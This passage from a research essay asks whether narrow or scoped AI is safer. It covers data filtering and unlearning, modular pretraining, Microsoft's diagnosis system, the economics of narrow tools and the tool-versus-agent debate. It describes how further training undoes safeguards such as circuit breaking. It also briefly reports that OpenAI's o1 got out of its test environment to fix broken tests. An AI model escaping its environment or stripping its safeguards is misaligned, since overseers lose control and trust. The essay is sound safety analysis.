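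Unlearning keeps the general model but trains it to do badly on one subject. The methods tried so far mostly hide a skill without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this kind consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. This can happen even without hostile intent. In the paper's tests, ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could restore the dangerous ability by accident.

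### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would continue to lack knowledge of a subject left out of its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and kept text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them.

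The filter first flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The review used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

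The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities (general knowledge, reading and everyday physical reasoning). But the models were weak for their time, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the missing subject to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. That is a strong result compared with unlearning but a modest one in absolute terms, because the training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who could run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The relatively harmless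 collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

Measuring ignorance was also harder than it would have been for MYCIN, whose builders could search its rules to confirm that a subject was missing. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers had to discard questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even with a better test, when one attack fails, a different one might still bring out the knowledge.

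The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied. When the researchers gave them the summary of a relevant biology paper, they answered questions about it well. A gap in a model's knowledge therefore offers less protection if the model can search the web, so this kind of domain limit partly depends on an access limit. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. However, a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model's help.

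A filtered model is nearly the reverse of an expert system like MYCIN, because it covers almost every subject except one instead of only one. Filtering is useful against people who want help with a weapon, but it does little about a system that pursues goals of its own. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Goal-seeking is probably closer to a tendency, since nearly everything people write about involves someone pursuing a goal.

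### Removable skills

Filtering removes a subject for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group of users, but training a leading model even once is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get several versions from one training run. They call the method GRAM, and it works as follows:

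1. The developer labels the training text by subject. In the main experiment, most of it was general, and about 1% covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.
2. Each layer of the network gets a large core block and a small module for each of the four subjects.
3. When the network trains on virology, both the core and the virology module are active. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
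4. When the network trains on general text, a random module is sometimes switched on as well. The core learns to work with or without it.
5. After training, the developer switches off the modules that a particular user shouldn't have.

Four modules give 16 possible combinations. Training separate filtered models for just five of them would take five times as much computing.

Roland and colleagues score each version by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the version predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small trial on children's stories, the version with the right module averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. With the module for deadline stories switched off, it scored 0.61 on those stories. A model that had never seen a deadline story scored about the same,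 0.65.

Those scores show how much a model can learn about a subject it wasn't trained on. Most of what makes a children's story predictable is ordinary English, which no filter for deadlines would remove. The problem is more serious when a dangerous subject overlaps with a useful one, as virology does with vaccine research. Roland and colleagues concede that it may then be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

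GRAM worked better in larger models. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they kept their knowledge of the wanted subjects but did progressively worse on the removed ones, probably because a larger model uses more of its training to learn details found only in specialised text. GRAM also removed subjects more effectively than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the text labelled, its average score on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learns it anyway. With GRAM, such text seems to train mainly the module that already specialises in virology.

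These are the best results so far for removing a skill selectively, with only a small loss of general ability. An earlier version of the technique caused a larger loss. In tests on models trained on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model trained with that version finished with roughly the general ability that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

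GRAM's durability is less certain. The skills it removed were about as hard to restore with further training as skills kept out by filtering the training data, while the unlearning method in the same comparison lost most of its effect. But that further training used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Nobody has tried GRAM on a leading model, or checked whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would spread the skills out again.

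### Limited ability and limited use

The cheapest way to make a narrow product is to put a general model behind a narrow interface. The developer instructs the model to discuss only medicine, trains it to refuse other requests, or adds a filter that checks its answers. Roland and colleagues note that these measures restrict a model's output but leave its abilities intact, so a determined user may find a way around them. A general model instructed to discuss only infections retains what it learned about car horns, whereas MYCIN could not have diagnosed a faulty one whatever the physician typed.

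Such a product has a limit on use rather than a domain limit, which is enough for many purposes. If a pharmacy's chatbot declines to do a customer's tax return, the customer doesn't care whether it could have done it. The chatbot's abilities outside its permitted use can even make it less brittle.

The difference matters more for the argument that a scoped system is safe because it lacks broad competence. A general model behind a medical interface still has broad competence, so the product's safety depends on the limits on its autonomy and access, and on whether its restrictions withstand attempts to bypass them. Anyone who obtains the model itself can run it without the restrictions in the surrounding software.

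### Microsoft's diagnosis system

Microsoft's medical program is a good test of the distinction because Suleyman used it as his main example of a superintelligence focused on one field. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how his company built it. The program, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions and control software that runs on another supplier's general model, which Microsoft didn't retrain. Its developers worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got their headline results with o3. They also ran it on models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families.

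The software has one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the others' work. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient, and a second model with the full case file gave further details only on request. For comparison, 21 generalist physicians worked through some of the 56 most recent cases.

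| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with one panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the general model. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 added 29 percentage points, while adding one panel to o3 added about three, a gain small enough to be chance. The panel helped o3 more clearly by cutting the cost of testing by 40%. It improved accuracy more for weaker models, and the average gain across suppliers was 11 points.

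In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel's early hypotheses included poisons a patient could find in a hospital, and a question about hand sanitizer led it to the correct diagnosis for $795. Lenat wanted to give expert systems this sort of unstated general knowledge, such as that hospitals have sanitizer on hand and that someone craving alcohol might drink it.

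Microsoft's researchers also attribute the high scores to breadth, saying that leading language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, which no single doctor can do. They note that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck helped hold back earlier diagnostic programs. Using a general model let them avoid that bottleneck, but it means the system can do whatever o3 can do, and only the surrounding software keeps it on medicine. The result therefore gives only weak support to Suleyman's claim that a medical superintelligence would be easier to contain.

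The comparison with doctors was also less lopsided than Suleyman suggested. The average physician scored about 20%, which he gave as the score of the best doctors, and the best physician reached 41%. The physicians couldn't look anything up, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study couldn't measure how often the program would find a disease that wasn't there.

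*Science* published an updated version in October 2026. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) says the program scored 83%, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. The program did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement again came from stronger underlying models. It scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). These tests were all simulations, and Microsoft plans to test the program in a Boston hospital, according to *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026).

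Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* announces that the company and the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, are developing a leading model designed specifically for healthcare. How they build it will determine whether it is really limited to that domain. If they give a general model extra medical training, as is usual, it will know more medicine than o3 but will probably still be able to write software and explain how a car horn works.

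## Would general models displace narrow tools?

Companies that gave up on expert systems in the 1980s couldn't buy a general AI system to do the same job, as companies can today. A narrow tool that works well and is affordable to maintain can still lose customers to a general model they already use for other things. The history of expert systems can't show how strong this pressure is, so the evidence has to come from recent cases.

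### A buyer's comparison

Suppose a company needs a system for T years. A dedicated tool costs f to build and u a year to maintain. A general model costs a to adapt, and r a year to use and check. The totals are:

dedicated tool = f + uT

general model = a + rT

The dedicated tool usually costs more at the start, so it can win only by being cheaper each year. In that case the totals become equal after:

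T = (f − a) ÷ (r − u)

Take some invented figures for software that sorts insurance claims. The dedicated tool costs $2 million to build and $300,000 a year to maintain. The general model costs $200,000 to adapt and $500,000 a year to run, made up of $100,000 in fees and $400,000 for staff who check its answers. The tool catches up after $1.8 million ÷ $200,000 = 9 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

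| Invented change | General model's yearly cost | Years until the tool catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 9 |
| Fees fall by 90% | $410,000 | About 16 |
| Checking costs half as much | $300,000 | Never |
| 50 extra serious errors a year at $10,000 each | $1,000,000 | About 2.6 |

In this example, the cost of checking matters more than the supplier's prices. The last row adds the cost of errors, which the formula omits. The formula also omits the delay while developers build the tool, the risk that a supplier withdraws a model, and the value of one system that can do other jobs.

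A company that already owns the tool has spent the $2 million and can't get it back. Over the next five years, keeping the tool would cost $1.5 million and switching would cost $2.7 million. General models could therefore stop companies from ordering new narrow tools long before they replace existing ones.

Neither total includes harm to people outside the company. If a narrow tool lowers the risk of a catastrophe, the buyer gets almost none of that benefit and has little reason to pay for it.

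### Finance and medicine

Finance is an early example of how quickly these comparisons go out of date. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compares it mainly with three general models, which Bloomberg's researchers chose for their size, training data, performance and, above all, availability to them. Bloomberg's model was clearly better at financial tasks, but the three didn't include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. By May, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) was already testing the newer general models on the same kind of work. A company that builds a specialised model has to commit the money before it knows which general models its model will compete with.

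In medicine, specialised systems began with a large lead. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters easily beat much larger general models that had been given instructions and examples but no clinical training. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reported that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 2–10% of doctors' questions. OpenEvidence, an assistant that looks up medical research, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, which carries out a new comparative study on request, did so for 58%. The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

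By 2026 the gap had closed or reversed, depending on the study. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4% of US medical licensing questions right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two specialised tools about 62%. The general models also did better on questions from practising physicians.

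Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They showed 149 US physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without revealing which system wrote each one. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter of the two, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so length may explain part of its low score.

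Neither result is conclusive. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng and colleagues' study and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished. The rival study that Feng and colleagues discuss used 12 graders from one institution and took its questions from the ChatGPT account of a hospital system or other organisation. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions its own users had asked. Doctors may ask different tools different questions, so both results could be right.

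These specialised assistants are much broader than MYCIN. They run on language models and add medical sources, training and an interface for doctors, so they compete with general models partly as a different way of packaging similar technology. Training on medical text doesn't guarantee an advantage. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, only one medical model, MedGemma-27B, often ranked near the top, and the others did no better than several general models. The researchers warn against blaming specialisation for the weak results, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

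OpenEvidence has kept its users regardless. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about a study in *JAMA*, reports that the number of clinicians using the product each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to over 703,000 by June 2026, and that 90% return from one month to the next. Three of the study's authors work for the company. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced a model that scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The company also released three other models, free to US clinicians. A free product with a familiar interface can keep its users even when a rival scores higher.

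The *JAMA* study also suggests that checking is harder than buyers might assume. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. About a third of questions were about treatment and only 14% were about diagnosis, although most published tests cover diagnosis and exam questions.

### Mathematics

General models have displaced specialised ones most clearly in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages first, and the systems then took two to three days to solve four of the six. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in English and solved five within the 4.5-hour limit. This version was still partly specialised. *Advanced version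 of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google had given it extra training in mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some hints for olympiad problems.

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics, did the same in an investor's own test.

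Specialised systems kept their lead longer in formal proof, where a program has to write every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university competition. Seed-Prover 1.5, a system trained for formal proof, solved 581 of them, while GPT-5 solved 28 with only a short series of attempts.

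By October, GPT-5.5 had solved 670 of them. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran it and other general models in a simple loop:

1. The model edits a proof. Lean checks each edit and returns any errors, along with what remains to be proved.
2. When the model submits the proof, a separate program checks it against the original problem.
3. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and the failed attempts, and the main model continues from there.
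4. The loop stops when a proof passes or the budget runs out.

Some successful proofs took over a thousand rounds, so the jump from 28 to 670 reflects a much larger budget as well as a better model.

Costs fell too. AlphaProof had proved 50 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, matched that with an estimated limit of $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 78 with a larger budget. The comparison between methods is unfair because the general models are newer, but a buyer choosing today would face the same age gap.

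The specialised provers also shared a weakness with expert systems. *LAMP* (2026) notes that they become less effective in unfamiliar areas of mathematics, and that the largest need a lot of computing power to run. Two other specialised systems kept up on accuracy, also solving every solvable PutnamBench problem, but they cost more than GPT-5.5 in the simple loop.

One of the two, Humanfia, is specialised only in its surrounding software, which also runs a fairly simple loop.

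### Proteins, weather and scans

General models have not displaced narrow ones in parts of biology. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis, John Jumper and David Baker for work on predicting protein structures and designing proteins. A structure predictor takes a protein's chain of amino acids and predicts its three-dimensional shape.

In biology, small models have recently beaten larger ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, outperformed the previous leaders on a standard benchmark. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, beat one with 40 billion. The larger models were also biology models, so these results don't compare narrow models with general ones like GPT or Claude.

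Breadth can also help within a science. According to Stanford HAI, a model trained on many kinds of physics simulation did up to 29 times better than models specialised for particular ones. It covered a wider domain than those models but was still limited to physics, so it was not a general model.

Weather forecasting shows why some tasks suit a dedicated model. FourCastNet 3, a weather model from Nvidia and its partners, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes on a single chip. It covers the world with a grid of about a million points (1,440 × 720), spaced a quarter of a degree apart. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need almost three hours to give the temperature at every point for a single moment. Developers could give a general model a different way to produce numbers, but they would then be building a weather model inside it.

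The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European countries fund, already uses an AI model in its regular forecasting. It extended this work in several directions in late 2026:

- ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean together.
- A separate model produces experimental 10-day forecasts of aerosols and reactive gases, as ECMWF (2026) announced in October.
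- ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a system that works directly from measurements. Ordinary forecasting first combines them with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.
- ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

Most of these are trials. The announcements aren't evidence that the forecasts are better, but they do show that a forecasting centre is still investing in dedicated models. The main technology these models might displace is physics-based simulation, which is also a narrow tool.

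A typical radiology AI tool looks for only a few findings. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* puts such tools in a different category from general chatbots and clinical assistants because their evidence, risks and equipment needs differ. A US hospital also can't freely swap authorised stroke-detection software for a chatbot, since the replacement would generally need authorisation for that use.

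A specialised model can also be far cheaper. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google, beat much larger general models on some medical image tasks. The smallest MedGemma model cost about a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. Weakness with images probably contributed to the general models' losses, since misread pictures also caused most of such models' mistakes on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

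However, MedGemma isn't narrow in the sense that scoped AI requires. Google built it from a general model, and it did only slightly worse on non-medical tests than general models of the same size. A hospital could save money by choosing it, but the model would be only weakly limited to medicine.

A radiology tool that detects only strokes won't report a tumour in the same scan, so a radiologist still has to read the whole image. If a general model could reliably read everything and obtain authorisation, it would save the radiologist much more time than a dozen separate tools.

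### When is a narrow tool likely to last?

The cost comparison suggests five conditions that should favour a narrow tool:

- The task uses unusual data, which makes a general model expensive to adapt.
- The task changes slowly, which lowers upkeep and lets the company spread the cost of building the tool over more years.
- Answers are cheap to check, so developers can train and test the tool without paying for much expert time.
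- The work demands very fast or very cheap answers, which raises the yearly cost of a large general model.
- The law requires approval for each use, so a general model has to go through the process again.

The cases support some of these better than others:

| Task | Unusual data | Slow change | Cheap checking | Strict speed or cost limits | Approval needed | Better option in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
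| Clinical questions | No | No | No | Sometimes | Depends on use | Disputed |
| Formal proof | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | General model |
| Protein prediction | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | No | Narrow tool |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow tool |
| Radiology | Partly | Mostly | No | Sometimes | Yes | Narrow tool, on limited evidence |

Easy checking and slow change can't be enough to keep narrow tools in use, because formal proof has both and general models still took it over. Easy checking probably helped them. Lean rejects a bad proof no matter which system wrote it, so a general model can make hundreds of mistakes and waste little more than computing time. In the formula, easy checking reduces the general model's yearly cost as well as the cost of building a specialised tool.

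Unusual data fits the pattern better, but it may protect narrow tools only temporarily. Lean code was unusual, so specialised provers had an advantage until general models got good at writing it. But Lean is a written language, like the programming languages these models already knew. Weather grids and protein structures are less like text, so narrow tools may keep their advantage there for longer.

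Required approval is the only one of the five that a government can create directly. It can keep a general model out until somebody has tested it for that use, though it doesn't make a narrow tool better or cheaper.

The five cases suggest that narrow tools will survive mainly in technical work with its own kinds of data. Five cases can't establish a general rule, though, especially since anyone who knows the outcomes can find conditions to match them. Office work, research and programming rely mostly on text and code, and the tasks vary from day to day, so buyers there have much less reason to choose a narrow tool. Yet a capable general agent would have the widest reach in these same jobs.

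### General models that call narrow tools

A buyer can sometimes use a general model and narrow tools together. The general model can interpret a request, pick a specialised program, run it and explain the result. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) describes "skills", which help AI agents find and use the centre's weather data. If a builder asks whether it will be too cold to pour concrete on Thursday, the agent could fetch the forecast that a dedicated weather model produced for the site, compare it with the minimum temperature for the concrete and answer in a sentence.

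Scientists in other fields already combine general models with narrow tools. Stanford HAI lists a chemistry agent with 137 external tools and a materials assistant that pairs a language model with separate networks for predicting a material's properties.

In mathematics, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connected Anthropic's general coding agent to other language models, a search engine for known theorems and the proof checker Lean. The resulting system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, two more than Aristotle, a specialised system. It had solved only four without the tool that drafted proofs in ordinary language. That tool ran on Google's Gemini, so much of the improvement came from adding another general model. Moalla and colleagues later solved all 12 with GPT-5.2 and their simple loop. They spent about $82 on the hardest problem, for which Liu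 and colleagues had allowed about $1,000. General models may need fewer specialised tools as they improve, but both systems still relied on Lean to check the proofs.

A narrow checker like Lean offers some protection because it rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive the general model makes them sound. But Lean only checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement as written. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture because the formal version was missing a condition, although mathematicians had proved the actual conjecture years earlier. Liu and colleagues found that their agent could notice a false statement and rewrite it. This is useful when a mathematician reviews the change, but otherwise the agent could return a valid proof of a statement nobody asked it to prove.

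This arrangement keeps narrow tools in use without limiting the whole system. The weather model can only forecast the weather, but the agent that calls it may also be able to send emails, write code and place orders. As with Drexler's services, limiting each tool isn't enough. A developer also has to restrict which tools the agent can reach and decide which actions need a person's approval.

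## Would bounded tools stay bounded?

Limits on a system's autonomy and access create work for people, who must approve each step, copy data into the system and carry out its recommendations. Physicians using MYCIN had to do this work because the program wasn't linked to the hospital's other computers. Developers today can remove much of it by giving a model the right accounts and letting it act. These limits therefore last only as long as someone is willing to accept the extra work or a rule requires them.

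### Why a tool might become an agent

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that systems confined to giving advice will lose out to systems that act, because agents save more labour and because the freedom to choose actions makes a system better at learning and at answering questions.

The labour argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to account for most of the time. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to draft a reply to a customer and an employee takes one minute to approve it:

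| Speed of the AI | AI's time | Employee's time | Gain in speed from removing the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 minutes | 1 minute | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 minutes | 1 minute | 12 times |

The employee hasn't changed, but keeping the check has become a far greater disadvantage. Gwern's example is high-speed share trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading.

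Human checks on a tool's output may also become less useful. According to Gwern, grandmasters playing "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program, chose most of the moves themselves in the late 1990s and used the program to catch blunders. A few years later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Every chess game has a clear result, so players could tell when their own input was making their play worse. A hospital would find it much harder to measure whether a human check helps, and might drop one that was still preventing harm.

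The learning argument is that a system can learn from fewer tests if it chooses each one after seeing the last result. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. A plan fixed in advance would need about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses as it goes can start at 500, rule out half the range and repeat, so it needs only about 10. Gwern cites savings of this kind for systems that choose which examples to learn from.

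But the engineer could run those 10 tests by hand on the system's advice. Gwern uses "action" for almost any choice a system makes, and many of these choices loosen no safety limit:

| What the system chooses | Example | Limit it loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Where to direct its computation | Concentrating on the relevant part of a sentence | None |
| Which existing data to learn from | Picking the hardest examples in a fixed collection | None |
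| Which new data to get | Searching the web for informative images | Access |
| How to design its successor | Testing thousands of network designs | Autonomy, if nobody reviews the result |
| What to do in the world | Practising with a robot arm | Autonomy and access |

AlphaGo became superhuman at Go while acting only on a simulated board. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then improved by playing against itself. Developers can train systems to write formal proofs in the same way, but nobody has an equally good simulation of a patient or a company.

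Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only report an answer, so being able to act can't make it worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only how well the two systems do the task, so a buyer who worries about rare disasters could still prefer the tool.

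Gwern expects systems that learn whether users found their answers useful to give more relevant ones. The safety case for Scientist AI relies on Bengio's condition of consequence invariance, which rules out training on that kind of feedback, so the Predictor may be somewhat less useful.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that companies build agents because customers want them, but think that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If they are right, a developer can't keep a capable model passive just by selling it as a tool. The developer would have to limit it with controls outside the model, such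 as restricting which accounts it can reach.

### The case for a slower handover

Drexler doesn't deny that agents are useful. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated". In his 2019 report, he argues that narrow services will still do most of the valuable work. He distinguishes how developers train a system from what the system does afterwards. A translation program may learn by trial and error, with a reward for each good translation, and still do nothing but translate when people use it.

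A related reply is that a language model gets most of its competence from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action. On this view, making a model into an agent adds only a thin layer to a large set of abilities it learned passively. This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers now also train models heavily by trial and error on mathematics, programming and computer use. If the reply is right, it also means that turning a tool into an agent takes little extra work, which is a problem for anyone who wants tools to stay tools.

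Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the handover to be slow for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do in a demonstration from what organisations will rely on it to do. One of their examples is Epic's sepsis model, which performed far worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. They expect unreliable systems to be bad business as well as dangerous. They also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

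Long tasks make the reliability problem worse. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% a step, the figure rises to about 90%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so they may do better. Still, errors accumulate over long tasks, which is why a company might keep a person in charge of an agent that looks excellent in a short test.

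Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about timing. Poor reliability is a reason to limit agents' autonomy only until they become reliable, and the gain from removing the person grows over the same period. The institutional reasons they give, such as regulation and legal responsibility, could last longer, but only if governments and courts keep them in force.

### What companies and users did

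Chat models gained most of the abilities that Karnofsky's tool would have lacked in under two years:

| Date | Product | What it let a model do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Fill in forms and place orders in a web browser |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer |
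| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Combine a browser, code and connected accounts such as email |
| Early 2026 | OpenClaw | Act through a user's own computer, messaging apps and accounts |

OpenClaw is the most worrying of these for anyone who relies on access limits. It is free, open-source software that people install themselves, so they decide which accounts to connect without needing any company's approval.

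By late 2026 companies were also putting several people's agents into the same space. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) lists a DoorDash tool that lets agents add to a shared food order, and Slack channels where coding agents work alongside a whole team. It also cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code would write at least 20% of daily commits, or saved changes to software, by the end of 2026.

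Surveys of companies show a slower change. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting. In any single function, such as finance or marketing, no more than about 10% had got past experiments. Those figures are a year old, so adoption is probably higher now, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations would adopt agents more slowly than individual enthusiasts.

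Agents have spread fastest in programming, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo because a programmer can run tests and restore the previous version of a file. This supports the view that reliability affects where agents spread. The evidence from programming is less reassuring about how closely people check what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had partly replaced approving each step with watching for problems, which is quicker but catches an error only after the agent has started to make it.

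### Has Microsoft kept to its domain-specific aim?

Microsoft's products since Suleyman's November 2025 essay are a useful test of whether a company keeps to limits it sets itself. In June 2026 Suleyman announced seven models that Microsoft had developed. Several do one kind of job, such as transcribing speech or generating images, but the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model that Microsoft advertises for both mathematics and software engineering. Another, MAI-Code-1-Flash, is an agentic coding model. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) lists an updated version of the model as part of GitHub Copilot.

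So the models already go beyond one domain each, and at least one is meant to take actions. This doesn't strictly break Suleyman's promise, because he said only that the systems would "tend towards" single domains, and none of these models is a superintelligence. But a promise this loose can't do much to restrain the company.

The June announcement also included Frontier Tuning, a service that trains Microsoft's models by trial and error on a customer's own work. The training material includes records of the steps and decisions an agent took to complete a task. This is the kind of product we would expect if Gwern's argument is right, since the model improves by learning from action. The results partly support Drexler too. Microsoft reports that a version tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to 10 times more efficient. But that version was specialised in carrying out the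 work, so its specialisation did nothing to preserve a limit on autonomy.

Microsoft's planned health model with the Mayo Clinic is closer to the original aim. They intend it to cover the broadest possible range of clinical work and perform at a level that general systems can't match. Even if they succeed, a system that also places orders and schedules treatment would be limited to medicine but only loosely limited in what it could do on its own.

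### Do bounded parts make a bounded whole?

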